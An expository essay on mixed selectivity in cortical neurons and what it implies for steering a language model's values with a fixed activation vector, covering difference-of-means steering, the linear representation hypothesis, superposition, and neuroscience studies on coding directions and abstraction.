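# What mixed selectivity in neural populations implies for controlling a model's values with a single direction

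## Neurons, activations and steering vectors

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on two or more variables, for example on what an animal sees and on the rule it must follow. If neurons mix variables, the pattern of activity that codes one variable may change with the circumstances. This matters for activation steering, which changes what a language model does without retraining it. An engineer adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. If the model works in a similar way to those neurons, it might have no single pattern for honesty or refusal that the engineer could add in all circumstances to the same effect.

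### From one neuron to a population

For much of its history, neuroscience described the brain one cell at a time. An experimenter varies some property of a stimulus, records how fast a neuron fires, and plots the firing rate against that property to get the neuron's tuning curve. In Hubel and Wiesel's classic recordings from cats, many neurons in the primary visual cortex fired most to an edge at one preferred angle and less as the edge turned away from it. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) points out that the response of one such neuron is ambiguous, because it may fire equally to an edge ten degrees to the left of its preferred angle and to one ten degrees to the right. Neurons with other preferred angles resolve the ambiguity.

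The firing rates of n neurons at one moment define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example with three neurons, a stimulus S and a context C, where S and C can each be 0 or 1. The first neuron fires at rate S, the second at rate C and the third at rate 1 − S. The four combinations of S and C give four points: (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) when S is 0, and (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) when S is 1. These points are the corners of a rectangle, so they all lie in a plane within the three-dimensional space.

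The simplest way for a later stage to recover the stimulus from these firing rates is a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the rates with a threshold. A single downstream neuron can do roughly that. In the toy case, weights of 1, 0 and −1 give a sum of −1 when S is 0 and +1 when S is 1 in either context, so a threshold of 0 separates the two stimuli. The coding direction of a variable is the direction in activity space that separates two of its values, usually the difference between their mean activity patterns. For the stimulus, it is (1, 0, −1) in both contexts, the same as the readout weights.

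Recordings from the cortex are messier because many neurons there respond to mixtures of variables. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) stress in *The geometry of cognition* that a population can have separate readouts for different variables even when its individual neurons mix them.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

Language models have a close counterpart to the population point. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of typically several thousand numbers for each one. Each layer takes that vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the idea of this running total, called the residual stream. Its values at a given layer and token, called activations, define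 a point in a space, just as firing rates do. The match is imperfect because its coordinates are not neurons. A transformer's neurons are units inside the layers, and their output goes into the residual stream.

Activation steering moves the point. The most common recipe is the difference of means, which Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, set out for multiple-choice questions. Take a few hundred questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour of interest and one that does not. Append the letter of the first answer, run the model and store the activation at that letter. Do the same with the other letter, subtract, and average the differences over all the questions. The result is a steering vector v, one for each layer. To use it, replace the activation h at the chosen layer:

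h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away, without changing the model's weights. An earlier method, Activation Addition, took the difference between the activations for just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), averaging over many examples made the vectors more robust.

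Suppose a model had only three numbers in its stream. Two honest answers give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), with mean (2, 2, 2). Two dishonest answers give (1, 2, 4) and (1, 0, 2), with mean (1, 1, 3). The steering vector is the honest mean minus the dishonest mean, v = (1, 1, −1). If a new question gives the activation h = (0, 1, 2), steering changes it to (1, 2, 1) with α = 1 and to (2, 3, 0) with α = 2. A linear readout with v as its weights would score the original activation at −1, the same as the dishonest answers. It would score the first steered activation at 2, the same as the honest answers, and the second at 5, outside the range of the examples.

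Each unit of α adds 3 to that score, whatever the value of h. More generally, steering shifts a linear readout with weights w by α(w·v), which does not depend on h. This independence makes the method attractive, but it is an idealisation, since the steered activation passes through more nonlinear layers before the model produces a word. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector on the output depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows.

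In practice, steering results are uneven. Hundia and colleagues steered three open models on five behaviours, trying 22 layers at five strengths for each behaviour, or 110 steered runs. They scored each run by the share of 50 test questions that the model answered with the target answer. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at the best layer raised the score for "myopic reward" (preferring a smaller payoff now) from 0.24 to 0.98, and for corrigibility (accepting correction from people) from 0.44 to 0.92. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for sycophancy rose from 0.86 to 0.88, a gain of one question.

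### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding the same vector everywhere makes sense only on a certain view of how networks store information. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that they represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature is a property such as "this text is in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum:

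h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

Here x is the input, ρ₁(x) is how strongly the first feature is present in it, and w₁ is that feature's direction. A feature's strength depends on x, but its direction does not. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) calls this the fixed-direction assumption. Fixed steering, which adds the same vector at the same strength for every input, depends heavily on this assumption.

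In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that a large share of this work assumes the hypothesis without testing it. They distinguish a strong version, that all features have linear directions, from a weak one, that some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the way some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is enough for steering honesty if honesty is one of the features it covers, and the survey lists reports of linear directions for honesty, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy.

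A variable that seems poorly encoded under one definition can have a clean linear direction under another. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Readouts of whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99 per cent accurate. The two definitions differ because whether a black stone is "mine" changes with every turn.

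The word "direction" can also mean two different things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a steering vector is a displacement to add to an activation, while readout weights are a rule for turning an activation into a score. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. But if the units of the first axis change so that every activation's first entry doubles, the displacement's first entry also doubles, while the first readout weight must halve to keep the score the same. So a readout that recovers honesty from activations is not by itself evidence that adding its weights to those activations will make the model more honest.

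### Polysemanticity, superposition and mixed selectivity

Interpretability researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons were hard to interpret. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to dog noses and to metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. This is called polysemanticity, which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define as a neuron representing a mixture of unrelated features.

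Superposition is a property of the whole vector, in which a network represents more features than there are dimensions. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two features, each on or off, share the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. When both are on, they cancel and h is 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, both are on with probability p², so when features are rare, a nonlinear decoder can nearly always recover them from h.

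Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons might each respond to one feature, so that the feature directions are perpendicular. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original code exactly.

The concept of mixed selectivity comes from experiments with designed tasks. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, reported that neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of task variables. The experimenter chooses these variables, and the animal often has to combine them to get its reward, so they are often related through the task, unlike dog noses and metal poles.

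Black and colleagues treat mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' word for polysemanticity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the two as similar. Shi and colleagues see a substantive difference between them. The proposed benefit of mixed selectivity is that population activity varies along more dimensions across task conditions, which lets a linear readout draw more distinctions. That differs from packing many recoverable features into a vector of fixed width. The usual models of superposition also assume that most features are absent at any given moment, which keeps interference low, whereas a task variable has some value on every trial.

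Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition also assumes that each feature has a direction. That direction is the same for every input, whether the features outnumber the neurons or are only rotated relative to them. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated things even when every feature's direction is fixed.

### The argument against a fixed vector

A model's values, in an operational sense, are the priorities it shows in its judgements and choices, together with the internal activity that predicts or changes them. A model that gives way to a user's mistaken opinion shows one such priority, and a model that refuses dangerous requests shows another. The definition leaves open whether the model cares about anything. (In neuroscience "value" usually has a narrower meaning, the reward an animal expects from an option.)

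The argument from cortex against steering values with a fixed vector has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neurons in the cortex mix variables.
2. Mixing makes the coding direction of a variable depend on context.
3. Language models resemble the cortex in this respect.
4. So one fixed vector cannot control a value in a language model reliably.

Tye and colleagues support the first premise by describing pure selectivity, a response to only one variable, as "more of an exception than the rule" in cortex. On the second premise, *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) describes the selectivity of mixed neurons as "highly context-dependent", but that description applies to single cells, and the premise is about the population. People often cite polysemantic neurons to support the third premise, but Tye and colleagues give a more direct argument. Units in artificial networks add up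 many signals and apply a nonlinear function to the sum, which makes some mixing almost unavoidable.

The conclusion is consistent with fixed vectors sometimes working, as the one for myopic reward did in Gemma. But for reliable control, the same vector would have to push behaviour in the same direction, and by a similar amount, across the contexts in which people use the model.

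## How mixed selectivity shapes a population code

The second premise of that argument, that mixing makes a coding direction depend on context, is true for one kind of mixing but not another. A neuron that responds to only two variables can show the difference.

### Three kinds of selectivity

Let v be the value of a stimulus, +1 if it promises a reward and −1 if it does not. Let c be the context, +1 under one task rule and −1 under another. The neuron's response, measured from its baseline firing rate, is

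r = a·v + b·c + g·v·c

The coefficient a is the effect of value and b is the effect of context. The interaction term g measures how much the effect of value depends on context. With the baseline, these three numbers can reproduce any four responses, so using the formula requires no assumption about how the neuron works.

In a neuron with pure selectivity, only one coefficient is nonzero, either a or b. In a linear mixed neuron, a and b are both nonzero and g is zero. In a nonlinear mixed neuron, g is nonzero. The table gives one example of each, with every nonzero coefficient set to 1.

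| v | c | Pure (v) | Linear mixed (v + c) | Nonlinear mixed (v + c + v·c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

When v goes from −1 to +1, the linear mixed neuron's response rises by 2 under either rule. The nonlinear neuron's response rises by 4 under one rule and does not change under the other.

With real recordings, researchers fit such a formula by regression. They count a neuron as nonlinear if the product terms clearly help predict its firing rate on data left out of the fit. The label depends on the variables they choose. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, which can be described as mixing two variables or as purely selective for praise. Similarly, in Othello, whether a stone is "mine" is the product of its colour and whose turn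 it is, so a unit with pure selectivity for "mine" has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and turn.

### The third dimension and exclusive-or

For a whole population, collect every neuron's a into a vector A, every b into B and every g into G. The mean activity pattern in each condition is then

v·A + c·B + v·c·G

If G is zero, every pattern is a combination of A and B, so all four lie in a plane, as in the rectangle example. If G points out of that plane, the four patterns are the corners of a tetrahedron and span three dimensions, the most that four points can span.

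With the extra dimension, a linear readout can solve problems that it can't solve in the plane. Tye and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, infers that the fruit is safe, and later finds one of the two fruits. It should eat if the fruit matches the smell. If c is the smell and v is the fruit, a readout neuron has to fire when c and v are equal and stay silent when they differ, which is a version of the exclusive-or problem.

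Without G, the patterns for the two matches are A + B and −A − B, and the patterns for the two mismatches are A − B and −A + B. Each pair adds up to zero, so whatever weights the readout uses, its scores for the matches have the same total as its scores for the mismatches. The readout therefore cannot put both matches above the threshold and both mismatches below it.

A weighted sum of three neurons' responses, v, c and v + c + v·c, can solve the problem. Weights of −1, −1 and 1 leave only v·c, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so a threshold of 0 separates the two.

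Four conditions can be sorted into "fire" and "stay silent" in 16 ways, and only two of them, exclusive-or and its opposite, need the third dimension. With more conditions, most sortings soon need many dimensions. Nonlinear neurons provide those dimensions only if they differ from one another, because copies of one neuron add no more dimensions than the neuron itself.

### Monkeys remembering two objects

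Rigotti and colleagues looked for these extra dimensions in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one at a time, with a delay after each. In recognition blocks, it then saw a second sequence and had to release a bar if the sequence matched the first. In recall blocks, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Four first objects, three second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions. A large proportion of the 237 recorded neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. For example, one neuron responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task after object C.

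A neuron is usually considered selective for the task if its average firing rate differs between recall and recognition. Rigotti and colleagues added noise to the responses until those averages were equal for every neuron, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. In the two-variable model, with the task as the context c, this is like setting b to zero and keeping g. A decoder could still identify the task from the population's activity. Its accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial as the monkey had more to remember and the number of conditions grew.

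Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality by counting how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could perform. There are 2²⁴ possible sortings, or nearly 17 million. The dimensionality is the base-2 logarithm of the number the readout can perform, so it can be at most 24, one more than in the geometric count above. During the second delay the estimate reached 24, whereas simulated neurons with pure selectivity and similar noise gave less than 8. The estimate relies on constructed populations, which combined neurons from different recording sessions and, above 237 neurons, included extra ones made by swapping the object labels on real neurons.

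In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, the dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they made errors. A decoder could still identify both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each neuron's response removed the difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials, but subtracting the linear part did not.

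*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports something similar in mice that earned a reward by turning in the direction given by the exclusive-or of two cues. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about that direction on error trials than on correct ones.

Both results suggest that the brain uses the interaction term to choose actions. But they are correlations, and something else, such as a distraction, could disturb both the nonlinear responses and the choice. Rigotti and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to variation from outside the task.

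### Protection against noise

Nonlinear mixing can be useful even when no task requires exclusive-or. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) examines how reliably different codes carry information despite noise in neurons' firing.

Suppose objects are square or triangular and red or blue. One code has a neuron for each shape and a neuron for each colour, so a red square activates two neurons. Another has a neuron for each combination, so a red square activates only one. Both codes need four neurons. In either code, changing the square's colour turns one neuron off and another on, which moves the activity pattern by a squared distance of 2. But if energy is the sum of the squared firing rates, the first code uses 2 units for each object and the second uses only 1. If both codes use the same energy, the patterns for the red and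 blue squares are √2 times further apart in the second code, so noise is less likely to turn one into the other.

More generally, let objects have K features and let each neuron respond to one combination of O of them. Johnston and colleagues show that

(smallest distance between patterns)² / energy = 2O/K

so more mixing always separates the patterns better for the same energy. In many cases, they found, mixed codes make orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure ones with the same number of spikes. Since they group linear mixing with pure selectivity, the benefit belongs to the nonlinear kind. The price is in neurons. For six features with ten possible values each, the pure code needs 60 neurons and the fully mixed code needs a million.

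### The cost for new situations

In the fully mixed code, every object is equally far from every other. A red square is as far from a red triangle as from a blue triangle, so the code doesn't reflect the colour that the two red objects share. A readout trained to tell red squares from blue squares will rely on the neurons for those two combinations. Both are silent when a triangle appears, so the readout identifies its colour only at chance. In the code with a separate neuron for each colour, the same training would carry over to triangles perfectly.

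Random nonlinear mixing is less extreme but has the same weakness. In the two-variable model, G turns the coding direction of v when c changes, so a readout fitted in one context can fail in the other. Tye and colleagues describe this as a drawback of flexibility, because a code that keeps every situation distinct cannot use what the situations have in common.

A brain also could not mix every variable with every other. Twenty binary variables have about a million combinations, but only 2,048 if they are split evenly between two tasks and the brain mixes only within each task. Tye and colleagues propose that brain rhythms and neuromodulators (chemical signals) help select which variables to mix at a given moment. Maximal dimensionality in an experiment with three variables is therefore weak evidence that the cortex mixes all the variables it handles.

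### How random is the mixing?

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether neurons come in functional types. We can plot each neuron as a point with coordinates a, b and g. The code is categorical if the points form clumps, one for each type, and category-free if they form a single cloud.

The best-known evidence for a category-free code comes from Raposo and colleagues (2014), who recorded from the parietal cortex of rats. According to Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and reported it by choosing one of two ports. Few neurons responded only to the choice or only to the type of stimulus. Most responded to both, and a linear classifier could still easily decode the population's activity.

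Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion for the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, where they found distinct groups of neurons, including some tuned to confidence and reward. The two studies differ in brain area and task, so both could be right. Vaccari and colleagues describe an intermediate case in recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder. Separate groups of neurons represented the two body parts, but within each group, tuning to the side of the body and to whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement was mixed at random.

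Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia University, suggests in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that studies with a single electrode can overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things. Vaccari and colleagues also point out that a neuron may look specialised in a simple task only because the task didn't test its response to anything else.

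In the broadest test so far, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of 13,733 neurons in 43 regions across the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. The researchers described each neuron by its sensitivity to eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. For each region with at least 50 suitable neurons, they tested whether these profiles were more clumped than random points drawn from a single cloud of the same overall shape. Only the primary sensory areas for vision, hearing and touch were significantly more clumped. Clumping decreased from sensory towards cognitive regions. Neurons did form distinct types when pooled from across the cortex, because different regions specialise in different things.

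This is good evidence against types within most regions, at least in this task. But the statistical model explained on average only about 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, so it could miss types that differ in ways the eight variables don't capture. Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, told The Transmitter that neurons might also respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

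The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with "highly separable" in its title instead of "always high-dimensional", according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. The two phrases refer to different measurements. An essay in The Transmitter argues that much of the disagreement over dimensionality arises because researchers use the word to mean different things, so the same activity can be both high- and low-dimensional.

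Posani and colleagues used two measures. The participation ratio, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the activity varies along them, was lower in sensory regions than in cognitive ones. The second measure, like that of Rigotti and colleagues, counts how many sortings a linear readout can perform, and it was above 90 per cent of its maximum in every region. The two-variable model shows how the first measure can be low while the second is high. If A, B and G are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 1 and 0.1, the participation ratio is 2.02, barely more than for a flat code, but a linear readout can still solve exclusive-or if the noise is low enough. A near-perfect separability score therefore does not mean that the interaction term is large.

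The absence of types doesn't mean that the dimensionality is high, either. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, treat the grouping of neurons and the geometry of the population as related but separate. If every neuron has its own random a and b, but no g, the population has no types and its four patterns still lie in a plane, whereas the patterns of a population with four types, one for each condition, form a tetrahedron. Posani and colleagues point out that types do set an upper limit, since the patterns can span at most k dimensions if the neurons fall into k perfect clusters.

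More recent evidence favours some structure in the prefrontal cortex. In August 2026, Osako and colleagues reported on mice that judged whether two tones were the same. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes a cluster of prefrontal neurons that held the memory of the first tone and then, after the second tone, the planned response. These neurons act as a group, which is evidence against a fully random code, but what the group stores changes during the trial.

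### Linear mixing and the coding direction

Purely linear mixing seems to be uncommon in the cortex. Vaccari and colleagues write that experiments have found it only marginally, and Johnston and colleagues write that brain areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. How much a coding direction changes with context therefore depends on the size of the interaction terms relative to the variable's main effect. Counting mixed neurons does not measure this relative size.

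Suppose two neurons have responses v + c and v − c, where v and the context c are each −1 or +1. Both neurons mix the two variables equally, and v can't always be read from either neuron alone, because a response of 0 fits both values of v. When c is +1, the activity pattern is (0, −2) for v = −1 and (2, 0) for v = +1. When c is −1, the patterns are (−2, 0) and (0, 2). The difference between the patterns for the two values of v is (2, 2) in both contexts. Tye and colleagues make the same point more generally, that pure and linear mixed selectivity are equivalent for a linear readout because the patterns have the same geometry. Adding the fixed vector (2, 2) would switch v from −1 to +1 in either context and leave c unchanged, even though both neurons are mixed.

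## When a coding direction stays the same across contexts

The coding direction for value stays the same across contexts when value and context mix linearly, but an interaction between them can rotate it by an easily calculated amount.

### How far an interaction turns the direction

In the two-variable model, the mean pattern for value v in context c is v·A + c·B + v·c·G. Subtracting the pattern for v = −1 from the pattern for v = +1 cancels the context term c·B and leaves 2(A + c·G). The coding direction of v therefore points along A + G in one context and A − G in the other.

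The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If A and G are perpendicular, the cosine between the two coding directions is

(|A|² − |G|²) / (|A|² + |G|²)

where |A| and |G| are the lengths of the vectors. The table gives the result for four cases, chosen as illustrations rather than taken from recordings.

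| Length of G | Cosine | Angle between the directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| Half of A | 0.6 | 53° |
| Equal to A | 0 | 90° |
| Twice A | −0.6 | 127° |

When G is twice as long as A, the change in activity that signals a higher v under one rule points partly towards a lower v under the other.

A and G are nearly perpendicular in a large population if each neuron's a and g are independent and average zero. If they are not perpendicular, the angle between the coding directions under the two rules is different, but its cosine is still positive when A is longer than G and negative when G is longer. If G = 0.5A, the coding vector is 1.5A under one rule and 0.5A under the other (leaving out the factor of 2), so the direction does not change at all. Every neuron that responds to v then has nonlinear mixed selectivity, but context changes only the strength of the signal.

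A readout can also use an interaction that turns the direction only slightly. In the earlier example where A, B and G had lengths 1, 1 and 0.1, the cosine is 0.98. A population can therefore have the extra dimension that exclusive-or needs and still keep an almost fixed direction for v.

### Parallelism and generalization

Neuroscientists call a representation abstract when a variable keeps nearly the same coding direction as other variables change. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes two tests for this.

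The parallelism score is the average cosine between the coding directions of one variable in different contexts. In each context, the coding direction is the mean activity pattern for one value minus the mean pattern for the other. With two values and two contexts, the score is computed from four mean patterns and equals the cosine between the two coding directions.

Bernardi and colleagues add a step to avoid assuming in advance which conditions belong together. A variable splits the eight conditions into two groups of four, and there are 24 ways to pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other. For each pairing, they scale the four difference vectors to the same length and average the six cosines between them. They keep the highest average.

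Using the highest average cosine across pairings as the score can hide a change in the coding direction between contexts. Suppose A, B and G are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 0.1 and 1. The coding directions of v in the two contexts are then A + G and A − G, which have a cosine of 0. But pairing a high v in one context with a low v in the other gives the directions A + B and A − B, and their cosine of 0.98 becomes the score. To test whether one vector would suit both contexts, high and low v have to be paired within each context.

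Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) tests a decoder on conditions it wasn't trained on, instead of comparing directions. An ordinary test trains and tests the decoder on different trials from the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues split eight conditions into two groups of four, train a linear decoder on three conditions from each group, test it on the remaining two, and average the accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing them. Chance is 50 per cent. A score well below that means the decoder is systematically wrong, as it would be if the direction had reversed.

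The parallelism score can be high even when CCGP is low. Suppose there are two neurons and no interaction, with A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 1). In one context the patterns for high and low v are (4, 1) and (2, 1), and in the other they are (−2, −1) and (−4, −1). The coding direction is (2, 0) in both, so the parallelism score is 1. But a decoder trained in the first context puts its threshold at 3 on the first neuron and classifies both patterns in the second context as low, so its accuracy there is 50 per cent. Adding (2, 0) to the activity would still turn a low v into a high one in either context, so a fixed vector can work even when CCGP is poor.

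Conversely, CCGP can be near perfect even when the two directions are 53 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.6). If A, B and G are perpendicular and there is little noise, a decoder trained in one context makes almost no errors in the other, because the directions still point roughly the same way.

### Inferring a hidden rule

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to two monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden rule. On each trial, a monkey held down a button, saw one of four familiar images, and had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the four images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. The two sets of rules are the two contexts.

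After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. They then did better than chance on the other images, which they had not yet seen under the new rule. A monkey that relearned each image separately could not do this, so the monkeys had apparently inferred that the whole context had changed.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They first analyzed activity from just before the neurons could respond to a new image. The eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and a linear decoder could read most of these splits, with an average accuracy of 70 to 75 per cent. Few splits had a CCGP above chance, but the split by context and the split by whether the previous trial was rewarded did in all three areas.

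Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the code had more dimensions than its abstract variables needed. They simulated populations in which context, reward and action each had one fixed direction, and tuned them to match the recordings' CCGP. The simulated populations supported fewer splits than the real ones in every brain area. The monkeys' code was therefore both abstract and high-dimensional, as the two-variable model allows when the interaction is small relative to the main effect.

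The code for context changed once the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder could still identify the context with about 90 per cent accuracy, but CCGP for context was at chance, so the code did not carry over between conditions. At that time, CCGP for the monkey's action and the expected reward was above chance in all three areas. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the brain may mix context nonlinearly with the image to choose a response, but they had too little data from the moment of decision to test this.

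The CCGP for context, measured before the image, was 7 to 11 percentage points lower on trials where the monkey went on to make an error. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell on average, by 5 to 7 points, but this estimate was much less certain and the difference was not significant. The errors could therefore come from a loss of information as well as a change in the format of the code.

Artificial networks can develop similar codes. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. A decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four from the last hidden layer, but only the two trained splits had a CCGP significantly above chance. The network's design favoured these two only in that it was trained to output them.

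The monkeys had already mastered the task when the recordings began. In a similar experiment with people, reported in 2024, Courellis and colleagues could compare sessions before and after participants grasped the rule. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' account, they recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes implanted to monitor their seizures. The patients learned to answer "left" or "right" to each image for 5 or 25 cents, in a context that was hidden from them.

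In sessions where the patients inferred the rule successfully, the CCGP for context was above chance in the hippocampus but not in any other recorded area, including the medial frontal cortex. The abstract code appeared both when patients worked out the rule themselves and when the experimenters explained it. The frontal cortex result differs from the one in monkeys, perhaps because the monkeys had far more training or because the electrodes were in different frontal areas.

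A population can also keep its directions separate by coding different variables in different neurons. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* reports that in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, largely separate groups of neurons responded to a picture and to its context, a question. Each group's signal generalized across the variable that the other group coded. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. In the two-variable model, this corresponds to a small G.

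### Learning an exclusive-or rule

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) followed a population of neurons from the first day of training. Two macaques saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. A reward followed blue with square and green with diamond, but not the other two combinations, so only the exclusive-or of colour and shape predicted it. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen. As they learned, they increasingly looked away early on unrewarded trials.

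Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, moving the electrodes before each session to find new ones. They described every neuron by three coefficients, for colour, shape and the interaction, and compared the population with two idealised codes. In the random code, the three coefficients vary independently and by the same amount. In the minimal code, neurons respond only to the interaction. They show mathematically that the minimal code solves the task with the least firing.

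In the cosine formula, let v be the colour and c the shape. In the random code, A and G have about the same length, so the cosine for colour is close to 0. In the minimal code, A is zero, so the coding direction of colour is G for one shape and −G for the other, and the cosine is −1. In simulations of the minimal code, the CCGP for both colour and shape was below chance, as expected when the coding direction reverses. The exclusive-or keeps the same coding direction whatever the colour or shape.

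In the first quarter of training, the researchers could not distinguish the neurons' coefficients from the random code. By the last quarter, the coefficients had moved away from it and towards the minimal code. Decoding became less accurate for colour, for shape and for the shape's width, which never mattered. Decoding of the exclusive-or stayed about the same, but its CCGP rose strongly. On its own, that rise might merely reflect that the monkeys had begun to expect a reward, since reward and exclusive-or went together.

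A further experiment, with 356 neurons, avoided this problem by adding two new colours, pink and khaki. Each had the same role as one of the old colours in determining which shape would be rewarded. Wójcik and colleagues could compare the coding direction that separated blue from green with the one that separated pink from khaki, using activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether to expect a reward.

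Early on, a neuron's preference between the old colours did not predict its preference between the new ones (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the end, the correlation was 0.37. A decoder trained on one pair of colours also got better at classifying the other pair, until it did about as well as a decoder trained on that pair. Decoding within each pair had not improved, so the two directions had become better aligned while the amount of information stayed the same. Noise in single neurons lowers such correlations, so 0.37 probably understates the alignment.

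This is good evidence that learning can replace a context-dependent direction with a shared one. But each stage of learning used different neurons, and the monkeys practised a single rule for weeks. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that an animal that must switch among conflicting tasks might keep a high-dimensional code, and that the monkeys Rigotti and colleagues studied may have had such a code because they learned their task in separate parts. After learning, colour kept a shared direction as a cue the monkeys needed to identify the rule, while information that did not help to predict the reward became weaker.

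### When the signal stays the same but its use changes

Context can also change what the brain does with a signal without changing the signal's coding direction. The best-known evidence comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two monkeys saw a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the more common colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons, and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

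The coding directions for motion and for choice were nearly the same whether the monkey had to judge motion or ignore it, and motion moved the prefrontal activity by a similar amount in both contexts. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore moved the activity further than moderate motion that it was supposed to judge, yet had almost no effect on its choice. These recordings contradict the idea that the brain ignores irrelevant motion by filtering the signal out before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, or by turning the direction of either the motion signal or the choice signal so that the two line up only when motion is relevant.

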